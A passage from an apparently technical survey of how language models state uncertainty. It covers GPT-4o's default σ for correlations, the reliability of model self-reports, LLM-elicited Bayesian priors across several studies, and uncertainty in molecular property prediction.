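One could defend GPT-4o's prediction of zero with a small σ by arguing that it reflects what the model has learned about tables in general, namely that two arbitrarily chosen columns usually have little to do with each other. Trummer's data give this argument some support, since low correlations are more common than high ones among his 59,449 pairs of numerical columns.

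But strong correlations are far too common for a σ of 0.1. Trummer counted two columns as correlated if r was at least 0.9 or at most −0.9 and was statistically significant. A model with no training on the task classified every pair as correlated and was right 17% of the time, so about one pair in six meets this definition. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and σ = 0.1, the probability of an r that extreme is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

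The 17% gives us a minimum for σ. If 17% of pairs had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest had zero, the root mean square correlation would be √(0.17 × 0.81), or 0.37. The real figure must be higher, because the other pairs don't all have zero correlation. A prior centred on zero for an unknown pair of columns from these tables should therefore have a σ of at least 0.37. This is close to the 0.4 that Gong and Castro Fernandez reached by tuning, although their pairs were chosen differently.

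The strong correlations arise because tables often record related quantities, such as the numbers of literate women and literate men in Indian districts (0.98), the opening and highest prices of a stock on the same day (0.96), or total rooms and total bedrooms in a housing survey (0.93).

Few of the strongly correlated pairs seem to have similar names, so the 17% would hardly change if it covered only names that look as unrelated as random strings do. Trummer also tested a simple rule that called two columns correlated if their names had at least half of their words in common, and it found only about 1% of the strongly correlated pairs. The rule counts only whole words, though, so it would miss the similarity between columns called "1751" and "1752", which are years in one of the tables and have a correlation of 1.00.

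A narrow prior might still be adequate for most pairs of columns, but not for strongly correlated ones. With σ = 0.1 and a mean of zero, a correlation of 0.9 has a surprise of 39 nats, so a program looking for discoveries would put many everyday relationships at the top of its list.

### Other explanations for the 0.1

GPT-4o may simply tend to give round numbers, but not all language models do. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they can pick any number, while the same kinds of models without that training don't. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, repeatedly gave 47, 57, 42 and 73 when asked for random numbers up to 100.

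These favourites show that a number can recur across prompts without any calculation behind it. But rounding alone can't explain the 0.1, because 0.2 and 0.5 are just as round. A model that rounded a sensible σ for the random strings would have written 0.5 or 0.6, so something else must have kept the number small.

That could be a convention in the training text. Example code often uses 0.1 as the standard deviation of random noise, and GPT-4o may have learned it as the number that usually follows the words "standard deviation". Zhao and colleagues found an effect of this kind in GPT-3. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into categories of equal size, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, how often GPT-3 chose a name correlated with the name's frequency on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67. Nobody has shown the same for GPT-4o and 0.1, and OpenAI hasn't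 released the training text needed to count how often 0.1 follows those words.

The sample size could also be a convention. Textbook exercises often use 100 rows, so GPT-4o might give both 0.1 and 100 because they are common, without deriving one from the other. The two numbers would still fit the formula, because 1 divided by the square root of 100 is 0.1. The fit is some evidence of a real calculation, since other common sample sizes would not give 0.1 (50 rows give 0.14 and 1,000 give 0.03), but it isn't strong evidence because both numbers are such obvious choices.

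The prompt's ambiguous wording may also have contributed. The standard deviation of a correlation coefficient normally means its sampling variation, so an answer based on that meaning would be a reasonable answer to a different question. The warning against a standard deviation of zero may also have encouraged small values. This explanation is compatible with Gong and Castro Fernandez's, and it would account for why the model's answers involved sampling at all, but not for why the assumed sample size was always 100.

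On the published evidence, a habit of giving a small number explains the results at least as well as an assumed sample, and in fewer steps. It would also explain a σ of 0.1 next to a strong predicted correlation, which an assumed sample of 100 can't. The one extra piece of evidence for the assumed sample is that GPT-4o's output gave n as 100.

### How far to trust the model's own explanation

The question about sample size implied that GPT-4o had assumed one. GPT-4o would probably have given a number even if it had assumed nothing, and 100 is the natural choice. If its earlier answer of 0.1 was in its context, it could also have worked backwards to a sample size that fits.

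GPT-4o gave a σ other than 0.1 for four of the 50 random pairs, but it gave n = 100 every time. If the question about sample size covered the same 50 pairs, then in those four cases the stated σ probably didn't come from the stated sample size. A σ of 0.2, for instance, would need 26 rows, and 0.05 would need 401.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if the internal state or process it describes helped to cause the report. By this standard, the later answer of 100 is introspection only if an assumption of 100 rows was present while the model produced σ and helped to cause that answer. The consistency of 100 with 0.1 isn't enough to establish this.

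Models can sometimes meet a standard like this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much one feature of a product counts against another. The models then reported their weights accurately in separate conversations, where they couldn't see their earlier choices. Untrained models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights, so common sense wasn't enough to guess them. The review notes that the training might have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model later retrieved without observing its own decision process. In the review's own experiments on other kinds of self-report, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models' success didn't require access to their internal states.

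Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how such accuracy develops. They trained models on a decision task and found that the models could come to report their learned preferences accurately without being trained to do so. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, where the mechanisms that put things into words could presumably use them. In models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for deciding and for reporting were also more alike. The n = 100 answer lacks this kind of evidence, and outsiders can't collect it for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights. The accurate reports also came after long training on one task, whereas GPT-4o had no comparable preparation for questions about its sample size.

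Without such training, a model can judge poorly and still explain its mistakes fluently, even naming the right kind of error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* asked six recent models to identify an author's age group, told them the correct answer and had them explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and it mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 sessions. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

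Asking a question can also change what it is meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate moods such as happiness or interest from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared these ratings with readings from probes, which estimate a state from the model's internal activity. Where the two were clearly related, probe readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it. The question shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, as did a question about the length of the last response.

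The result suggests another reading of the 50 identical answers, though it concerns moods rather than sample sizes and comes from models that are probably much smaller than GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have come up with the number 100 only when the researchers asked for it, in which case the number is not evidence of how the model arrived at 0.1.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest new experiment is to put the number of rows in the prompt. If GPT-4o calculates a sampling spread, its σ for two random strings should be about 0.2 for 25 rows, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. If 0.1 is a default, σ should stay the same. A person who took the question to be about their own ignorance would also barely change their answer, but it would stay near 0.58. A model whose σ shrank with the number of rows would be more dangerous to rely on than one whose σ stayed at 0.1, because it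 would state the correlation of two meaningless columns to within 0.02 if the prompt mentioned 10,000 rows.

Another option is to change the scale by asking for the coefficient multiplied by 7, so that it runs from −7 to 7. A spread of 0.1 on the usual scale then becomes 0.7. If GPT-4o still answered 0.1, it would be repeating a familiar number, and if it answered 0.7, it would at least be adjusting its answer to the scale. Multiplying by 10 or 100 would be a weaker test, because the converted values of 1 and 10 are also common round numbers.

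A prompt that defines σ explicitly would test whether the original wording is at fault. It could ask for a σ large enough that the observed correlation falls within one σ of the prediction in 68% of similar cases, and add that σ must allow for not knowing what the columns contain. If the σ given for random strings rose to about 0.5, the original wording would explain much of the problem, and users could fix it by adding a sentence. If it stayed at 0.1, ambiguity would be a poor explanation.

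The probe should also include other uninformative inputs, such as real but unrelated words, blank names, and names like "column A" and "column B", which contain no more information than "abc123" but look less like a test. If GPT-4o gave a σ of 0.1 for all of these, that would show that the default doesn't depend on odd-looking strings. If it gave 0.1 only for the random strings, the 92% result for those strings would do little to explain why it gives 0.1 for real columns.

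A researcher could check the stated sample size separately by showing GPT-4o a conversation in which it had supposedly given a σ of 0.2 for two random strings, then asking what sample size it had assumed. An answer of 26 would mean that it works backwards from the σ in the conversation, and an answer of 100 would mean that it gives 100 regardless of the σ. Neither answer could come from memory of a calculation, because GPT-4o wouldn't have done one.

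Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the random-string probe on a newer model. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could take into account that the model has no information about the columns, or it could apply the sampling formula more carefully even though the formula doesn't answer the question.

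## Priors written for Bayesian analysis

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior and updates it with data. The narrower the prior, the more observations it takes to outweigh it. The width of a prior stated by a language model therefore implies a sample size, which we can compare with how much the model turned out to know.

### Width as a number of observations

The arithmetic is simplest for a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). After k heads in n flips, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

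(a + k)/(a + b + n).

With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on a coin's chance of heads, the posterior mean is the share of heads after adding *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails to the real flips. The sum *a* + *b* is the prior's *pseudo-count*. If the pseudo-count is 10 and the analyst flips the coin 10 times, the prior and the data have equal weight.

In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 turn verbal descriptions of a coin into values of a and b, then updated each prior with 8 heads in 10 flips.

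| Description given to the model | Prior | Pseudo-count | Mean before the flips | Mean after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, any bias equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fair, "quite confident" | Beta(5, 5) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Biased towards heads, "very certain" | Beta(18, 2) | 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Huang equates Beta(5, 5) with having seen 4 heads and 4 tails, counting from the flat prior Beta(1, 1). The total is therefore 2 lower than the sum of the parameters, a difference that matters only for weak priors.

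Two other descriptions expressed weak hunches, one towards heads and one towards tails. For these, Gemini gave Beta(1.6, 1.4) and Beta(1.5, 2), with pseudo-counts of 3 and 3.5. Across the five descriptions, Gemini's priors narrowed as the wording became more certain, with pseudo-counts ranging from 2 for no information to 20 for near certainty. GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.1 for correlations depended much less on the wording.

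The steps look conventional, though. Beta(1, 1) is the textbook prior for ignorance, and 10 and 20 are round numbers. Beta(5, 5) also seems too wide for someone who is quite confident that the coin is fair, because it leaves a probability of about 20% that the coin lands heads less than 30% or more than 70% of the time.

Huang's descriptions also told the model how confident to be. The experiment shows that Gemini can translate a stated degree of confidence into the width of a prior, but the model didn't have to judge how much it knew.

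As in the blood sugar example, a normal prior has a pseudo-count of s²/σ², where s is the standard deviation of single observations and σ is the standard deviation of the prior for their average. Linear regression predicts an outcome from several features. Each feature's coefficient is the change in the outcome when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. If the features are uncorrelated, the prior for a coefficient also has a pseudo-count of s²/σ², where s² is now the variance in the outcome that the features leave unexplained and σ is the standard deviation of the coefficient's prior.

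In one data set of New York house sales, discussed below, s² was 0.55 with prices on a standardised scale. A prior with σ = 1 would then carry about as much weight as half a sale, one with σ = 0.4 as much as three or four sales, and one with σ = 0.15 as much as about 25.

### Worth in accuracy and worth implied by width

A prior's sample size can also be measured by how close its centre is to the truth. The average of n observations has a typical squared error of s²/n, so if a model's guesses typically miss by e, they are as accurate as the average of s²/e² observations. The prior's width implies a sample size of s²/σ², which is e²/σ² times as large.

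A model is overconfident when its guesses typically miss by more than σ, because the width of its prior then implies more observations than the accuracy of those guesses supports. The implied sample size is s²/σ², so a modest error in σ produces a large error in sample size. With s² = 0.55, a guess that misses by 0.3 is worth about 6 observations, but σ = 0.1 gives it the weight of 55.

GPT-4o's errors on correlations were about three times its usual σ, so that σ corresponded to roughly nine times too many rows of data. Its guesses were about as accurate as correlations computed from 12 rows, although it had named 100.

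Zou and Liu give a formula for when such a prior does more harm than good. With uncorrelated features, the prior gives a lower expected squared error than the data alone as long as

n(e² − 2σ²) ≤ s².

If e is no more than about 1.4 times σ, the left side is never positive and the prior helps at any sample size. Otherwise it helps only up to a certain sample size. Suppose the guess misses by 0.3 and s² = 0.55. A prior with a stated uncertainty of σ = 0.1 then helps for up to 7 observations, one with σ = 0.2 for up to 55, and one with σ = 0.25 at any sample size.

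### Asking a hundred times

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked a model for the mean and standard deviation of each regression coefficient. They had a language model rephrase each of the prompt's two parts ten times, then combined the versions into 100 prompts. The final prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions.

If the answers have equal weight, the variance of such a mixture is the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the stated means. For example, if every answer has σ = 0.1 and the means have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mixture's standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.0025), or about 0.11. Rephrasing can therefore widen the prior only to the extent that the stated means differ.

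Combining answers in a *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies their distributions together, can make matters worse. If each answer has full weight, their pseudo-counts add up, so 20 answers of equal width count for 20 times as many observations as one. This would be right if the answers were independent. Zou and Liu tried it with 20 answers from Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model. On a diabetes data set, the pool's 90% intervals covered 76% of the true coefficients with one answer and 10% with 20. The average distance between the prior's centre and the truth stayed at 0.72, so the extra answers narrowed the prior without making its centre more accurate.

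Huang avoids this by weighting each of two answers by one half, which averages their pseudo-counts. The two weak hunches about the coin combine into Beta(1.55, 1.70), with a pseudo-count of 3.25. Huang describes this prior as slightly broader than either original, but its standard deviation (0.242) lies between theirs (0.249 and 0.233).

In Capstick and colleagues' experiments, the width of the priors depended on the information in the prompt in at least one extreme case. When the prompt contained the exact equation linking features to outcome, GPT-3.5-turbo returned narrow priors around the correct coefficients. For a heart disease data set, it often returned the standard normal distribution (mean 0, σ = 1). These priors led to the same average accuracy as an uninformative prior.

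The researchers find this reassuring because the model gave an uninformative answer when it was unsure. That is plausible, but the standard normal is also the most familiar distribution in statistics, and a model might produce it by default without assessing its knowledge. This default did little damage because it was wide. GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave considerably better priors for the same task.

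Capstick and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo uses the priors it writes. They repeatedly asked it to predict outcomes for randomly generated inputs, as a linear model would, and fitted coefficients to its predictions. These coefficients formed a second prior, the one implied by the predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum difference), the two priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 on the five clinical data sets, so what GPT-3.5-turbo wrote about a coefficient was a poor guide to how it would predict. The implied priors were often centred near zero. The researchers suspect that the written priors represent the model's knowledge better and that the model fails to apply this knowledge when predicting.

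The written priors were still useful. On private data about urinary tract infections in people with dementia, they gave good accuracy more than six months earlier in label collection than an uninformative prior did.

### "Moderately" and "weakly" informative priors

The kind of prior a language model is asked for can determine the prior's width and even its centre. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus for a "moderately informative" and a "weakly informative" set of priors for two data sets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete.

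In the moderately informative sets, all three models gave the right direction for every effect, such as stronger concrete with more cement and weaker concrete with more water. In the weakly informative sets, ChatGPT and Gemini set every mean to zero, while Claude made its priors wider but kept non-zero means.

The weakly informative priors from ChatGPT and Gemini thus left out information about the direction of the effects that the models had given earlier in the same answer. Many textbook examples of weakly informative priors are centred on zero, so the two models may have been following the usual meaning of the label. An analyst who saw only these priors would wrongly conclude that the models had no such information.

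Riegler and colleagues scored each prior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the distribution that the data supported. A score of zero means that the two distributions are identical. The score rises if the prior is narrow and in the wrong place, or if it is needlessly wide.

| Prior set | Heart disease, average score | Concrete, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, moderate | 2.15 | 1.67 |
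| Claude, weak | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Gemini, moderate | 4.04 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, weak | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, moderate | 2.38 | 22.50 |
| ChatGPT, weak | 4.19 | 3.73 |

Some of the priors were too narrow and others too wide. Claude's and Gemini's moderate priors were too narrow for heart disease but were better than their weak priors for concrete. ChatGPT's moderate priors for concrete were far too narrow, with a score of 68 for fine aggregate, and its weak priors were extremely wide in both cases.

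ChatGPT's weak priors for heart disease also show signs of a default width. When a prior is much wider than the distribution from the data, the score is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of their widths, minus one half. ChatGPT's score of 6.25 for cholesterol therefore means the prior was about 850 times too wide, while its score of 1.70 for sex means at most nine times. The cholesterol coefficient measures the tiny effect of one milligram per decilitre, whereas the sex coefficient compares men with women. A model that gave every predictor the same σ, whatever its unit, would produce this pattern.

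None of the priors improved predictions significantly. The data sets were large enough to outweigh them, so this result doesn't show which widths were better.

### Regression coefficients without names

Zou and Liu's study from November 2026 includes the closest repeat of the random-string probe on newer models. They used six main data sets, and later added 18 chosen by fixed rules and three artificial problems. A single prompt asked for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. Claude Opus 4.7 answered it three times for five of the main data sets, and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite answered it for all the problems. Zou and Liu then updated the priors with small random samples, starting at 20 rows, and compared the results with those from priors centred on zero.

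To rule out memorisation, one of the main data sets uses 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. Gemini's priors for this data set had the smallest errors of the six. With 20 sales to learn from, they reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best prior centred on zero, but this advantage was gone by 100 sales.

From the published figures, we estimate that Gemini's prior centres were about as accurate as coefficients estimated from 21 sales. The centres missed the eight true coefficients by about 0.16 each (root mean square), and the comparison uses s² = 0.55 and assumes uncorrelated features. Setting every coefficient to zero would have been about as accurate as using 10 sales, because the true coefficients are small. Much of a prior's benefit can therefore come from a guess that needs no knowledge of housing.

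For the probe, the researchers replaced the features' names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and removed the descriptions. The prompt still asked for an informative prior. Claude gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Gemini gave means at or near zero and standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

Both are reasonable answers from someone who knows nothing about the features. In five of the main data sets, the true coefficients had a root mean square size of 0.24 to 1.13, so a prior centred on zero would have needed a σ in that range. Claude's σ of 1 is wide enough for four of the five and nearly wide enough for the fifth, the Breast Cancer data. Gemini's σ is about right for the same four but too narrow for the Breast Cancer data.

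GPT-4o had also predicted zero for meaningless names, but its σ stayed at 0.1, while Gemini's changed. When the prompt included the names, Gemini's average σ was between 0.14 and 0.17 on three artificial problems based on formulas from physics and economics. If its σ without names was about 0.4 on these problems, as it was on most, the names raised the pseudo-count about sevenfold. This is good evidence that the σ a model states can depend on whether it has any information.

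The experiment asks about coefficients and uses names like "feature_1", which look less like test input than "abc123", so it is not an exact repeat. We can't tell whether the improvement came from the newer models, the different quantity or the different prompt. Claude's σ of exactly 1 is itself a conventional value, and it would be a harmful default if Claude also gave it for familiar features.

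Zou and Liu told Gemini that it could not use zero means for the nameless features, although zero was the honest answer. Gemini then gave nearly the same default pattern for every problem. The first coefficient was always positive, the second was negative in 94% of answers and the third was positive in 95%, with sizes that shrank from about 0.2. The signs were right 52% of the time, about as often as random guesses would be.

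### Swapping the descriptions

Zou and Liu also tested giving features the wrong descriptions. For the New York sales, they used neutral column names and shuffled the true descriptions among the columns in 20 different ways. Gemini's means followed the descriptions every time, so the model was responding to the text and not to a column's position in the list.

When the researchers instead kept the original names and shuffled only the descriptions, the priors hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, because the model relied on the names. Where the names meant nothing, as in a data set with columns called X1 to X8, the priors followed the wrong descriptions. In the worst case there, predictions were 53% worse than with a standard normal prior.

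A careful expert who read that a column called "cement" held the amount of water would suspect a mistake and widen the prior. Zou and Liu compared only the means, so their test doesn't show whether Gemini widened its priors.

### How often the stated intervals were right

A useful σ should not only respond to the presence of names but also be larger where the model makes larger errors. Zou and Liu report how many true coefficients fell inside the stated 95% intervals, and the median absolute error in units of the stated σ. If σ were the right size and the errors were normal, this median would be 0.67. Dividing the actual median by 0.67 and squaring the result gives the factor by which the stated width overstates the sample size.

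| Data set (number of coefficients) | Claude, coverage | Claude, sample size overstated by | Gemini, coverage | Gemini, sample size overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (10) | 100% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| California housing, partly synthetic (8) | 88% | 2 | 50% | 17 |
| Random coefficients (6) | 67% | 4 | 50% | 15 |
| Breast Cancer (10) | 40% | 9 | 10% | 46 |

The factors are newly calculated from the published medians, and each is based on only a few coefficients. In the third row, the researchers drew the true coefficients at random, so knowledge of the subject could not have helped.

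Claude seems to have used about the same σ for Diabetes and Breast Cancer, although its errors were much larger on Breast Cancer. The centres of its priors were off by about 0.24 per coefficient on Diabetes and 0.85 on Breast Cancer, 3.5 times as much. Measured in units of σ, the median error rose fourfold, from 0.5 to 2.0. It would have stayed roughly constant if σ had grown with the errors. Breast Cancer is a yes-or-no prediction task, so its coefficients are on a different scale and tend to be larger, and Claude didn't allow for that in its σ.

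The models also chose their means from a small set of numbers. Nearly all (98%) were multiples of 0.05, and the 306 means had only 28 distinct values. Zou and Liu call these values "stylized textbook magnitudes".

Some of the error arose because the models tended to give each feature's overall association with the outcome, whereas a regression coefficient describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Larger houses have more bedrooms and cost more, for example, but an extra bedroom in a house of fixed size may add nothing to the price. This confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error on the partly synthetic California data. Asking explicitly for the effect with the other features fixed, and supplying all the correlations between them, made little difference on real California data. The stated widths could thus be too small because they reflected uncertainty about the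 overall association instead of the coefficient. This is also one possible explanation for GPT-4o's 0.1.

The narrow priors still affected the results after updating on data. With 20 rows of real California housing data, 90% intervals from a nearly flat prior covered 89% of the coefficients, while those from a prior with Claude's means and standard deviations covered 64%. When Zou and Liu kept Claude's means but let the 20 rows determine the prior's width, coverage fell to 33%. A prior centred on zero whose width also came from the data covered only 59%, so estimating the width from so few rows is one cause of overconfidence.

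A σ that is too small can still improve predictions. On three data sets where the models' means were fairly accurate, the stated σ gave prediction errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than a σ estimated from the data. On the random coefficients, however, the stated σ did four times as much harm as the estimated one, relative to a standard normal prior. Using a small σ assumes that the means are good, and Zou and Liu advise against reading it as a measure of uncertainty.

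### Population statistics

The coefficient studies cover few quantities. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) has 178 statistics from three sources: 43 on salaries from the job site Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from the database PitchBook and 74 on health from NHANES, a US survey. To make memorised answers unlikely, the researchers combined conditions at random. One statistic, for example, is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Each condition had to shift the statistic by at least 5%.

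The models wrote a prior for each statistic. For comparison, the researchers also estimated each statistic from a small sample of real observations, such as five patients. The table shows how often the prior from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the true value than this estimate.

| Observations in the comparison | Glassdoor | PitchBook | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
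| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

One measure of the prior's accuracy is the sample size at which it beats an estimate from the sample half the time. That size is between 10 and 20 observations for NHANES and below five for Glassdoor. PitchBook has no clear figure, because the prior does equally well against five observations and against 30. A few companies raise enormous sums, so the average of 30 companies may be little more reliable than the average of five.

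The researchers summarize the priors as worth about five observations. They base this mainly on the average size of the errors. By that measure, most models did no better than five observations, and some did much worse. Even this modest amount of knowledge can be useful. In all three domains, combining o4-mini's prior with five observations gave a better estimate than the same five observations alone in about 70% of cases.

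The widths often implied a different number of observations than the models' accuracy did. In PitchBook, the models' spreads were narrower than those from five observations, but their errors were larger, which is overconfidence in the sense defined above. Even the best models needed about three standard deviations on either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values. For normal errors, 1.28 should be enough, so the widths overstated the sample size by a factor of around five. In Glassdoor, by contrast, Renda and colleagues found the models underconfident.

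A model's larger spreads went with its larger errors in NHANES, but not reliably in the other two domains. This relationship differed more between domains than between models.

The NHANES result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Its questions cover 14 basic quantities in different units, compared with four for PitchBook and only salary for Glassdoor. A model that gives larger spreads to quantities with larger values will usually also make larger errors on them, even if its spreads don't show which answers are weak. If the researchers ranked spreads and errors in their original units, this alone would produce a correlation. Glassdoor is a stricter test because it covers a single quantity, and the link there was unreliable.

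Renda and colleagues found that none of the changes they tried to settings or prompts had a consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. They varied the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) for GPT-4o and the amount of reasoning for o4-mini. They also tried different general instructions and asked for percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, instead of a distribution's parameters.

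Hobor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of reasoning in their study of population statistics, subtitled "Model size helps, extra 'reasoning' doesn't always". The models they tested were also much more overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors were normal, the stated spreads were about 3 to 17 times too small, and the sample sizes they implied were about 11 to 300 times too large.

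### What the prompt suggests

The ambiguity of "standard deviation" is one possible cause of a default. Renda and colleagues' prompt removes this ambiguity by specifying uncertainty about "the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations". Overconfidence remained in two of the three domains, so the ambiguity can't be its only cause.

But the same prompt may introduce a new default. If the model chooses a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities such as company funding, it must state σ on a logarithmic scale. The prompt lists 0.2 to 1.0 as "typical values" and includes worked examples with 0.3 and 0.5. A σ of 0.2 means that the true value is probably within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, and a σ of 1.0 means a factor of about 7.

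Suggested values like these can be badly wrong for a particular question. If a model used σ = 0.3 for the average weight of a group of adults and put the median at 90 kg, its 95% interval would run from about 50 to 160 kg, which is too wide for anyone who knows what adults weigh. For a type of company the model knows little about, even a σ of 1.0 might be too small.

The prompts that asked for percentiles or for a mean and standard deviation had no such range and gave about the same results, so the range probably had little effect on the overall scores. However, those prompts included worked examples with their own numbers, such as a standard deviation of 2.5 cm for the average height of men. Average scores also can't show whether a model repeated a suggested value. That would require counts of each σ, which Renda and colleagues don't give.

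Riegler and colleagues' study contains a small sign of such copying. The researchers asked the models to state their confidence in each of the two sets of priors, and gave 60% and 40% as an example. For heart disease, ChatGPT answered with exactly 60% and 40%, while Gemini and Claude both gave 65% and 35%. ChatGPT's moderate set scored better than its weak one, as its confidence implied, but for Gemini and Claude the weak set scored better.

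## Seven 2026 models predicting molecular properties

*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer models data before asking for their uncertainty, unlike the studies of priors. Each model received between 30 and 1,000 examples of molecules with measured values, then stated a prediction and a standard deviation (σ) for a new molecule. The stated σ varied between molecules and tended to be larger for molecules unlike any of the examples. This is the strongest published evidence against the idea that every language model has a fixed default, although σ was only a weak guide to which predictions were wrong.

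### The molecules and the prompt

The study uses four public data sets and tests 150 molecules from each.

| Data set | Measured quantity | Molecules | Most examples in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | How a compound divides between octanol, an oily solvent, and water | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| BACE | Potency against BACE-1, a human enzyme | 1,513 | 1,000 |
| Antiviral | Potency against an enzyme of the virus SARS-CoV-2 | 1,006 | 844 |
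| ESOL | Solubility in water | 1,128 | 976 |

All four quantities are base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.3 means the prediction is off by a factor of two, and an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

The prompt lists each example's measured value alongside its SMILES string, which represents the molecule's structure as a line of text (ethanol is "CCO"). The test molecule's string follows, with a request for a prediction and a "1-sigma uncertainty", defined so that the measured value should fall within one σ of the prediction about 68% of the time. Stated uncertainties can be checked against this definition, which leaves much less room for misunderstanding than the request to GPT-4o did.

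The panel consists of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers left out Claude Opus 5.5 because a content filter stopped its answers whenever a prompt contained 250 or more molecules. They asked each model every question three times and averaged the three predictions and the three σs.

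They also trained eight conventional methods on the same examples. The most useful for comparison are TabPFN, a model trained in advance on artificial tables, and a Gaussian process, which predicts from the most similar examples and calculates a larger σ when none are close.

### Checking for memorised values

A model that has memorised a published measurement will predict it with almost no error, so a test on such data partly measures recall. For three of the data sets, the researchers searched seven open collections of training text and tested only molecules that appeared in none of them. They also removed close variants of the test molecules, such as mirror images, from the examples.

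In a separate check, the researchers gave each model no examples and asked for the published value to three significant figures. A model that predicts well without having memorised the values will often get the first digit right, but it should get the next digits right only about as often as chance. None of the seven models did significantly better than chance on the lipophilicity, BACE or antiviral data. Six did on ESOL, so the researchers used ESOL as a comparison with memorised data.

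Results of this kind go out of date quickly. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) had found no evidence that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 models retrieved ESOL values word for word. Results also depend on the amount of reasoning. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 22 models on 12 benchmarks, found retrieval 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning levels.

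The models did learn from the examples on the three clean data sets, where their root-mean-square error fell by 8% to 37% between 30 examples and the largest context. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method on every data set. Its error on lipophilicity was 0.60 (about a factor of 4), compared with 1.17 (a factor of 15) for TabPFN.

### Larger uncertainty for unfamiliar molecules

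If σ reflects the evidence, it should be smaller when the prompt contains an example similar to the test molecule. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is calculated by breaking each into small fragments and dividing the number of fragments they share by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. Busch and colleagues computed the rank correlation between σ and each test molecule's highest similarity to any example on the clean data sets.

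| Source of σ | 30 examples | Largest context |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (median) | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| TabPFN | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Gaussian process | −0.97 | −0.89 |

The negative signs mean σ was smaller when the examples included a closely related molecule. A model that always stated the same σ would show no such relationship. The Gaussian process computes σ from the similarity between molecules, so its correlations are close to −1 by design. The language models had no such formula, yet their σ followed similarity about as closely as TabPFN's with 30 examples and more closely with the largest context.

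The result doesn't prove that the examples caused the differences. A large molecule with an unusual structure rarely has a close relative in the prompt, and a model might give it a large σ even without any examples. Separating the two explanations would require comparing σ for the same molecule with and without a close relative in the prompt. The data for this comparison exist, because the researchers repeated the contexts of up to 120 molecules with two other random selections of examples and published every reply. Their analysis compares different molecules within the same context, so it can't show whether σ for a given molecule shrank as the number of examples grew. Experiments that vary the amount of evidence directly could test that.

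Neither explanation is compatible with a universal default. Even if the models used only the test molecule, their σs varied between inputs in a pattern that makes chemical sense.

### A weak ranking of errors

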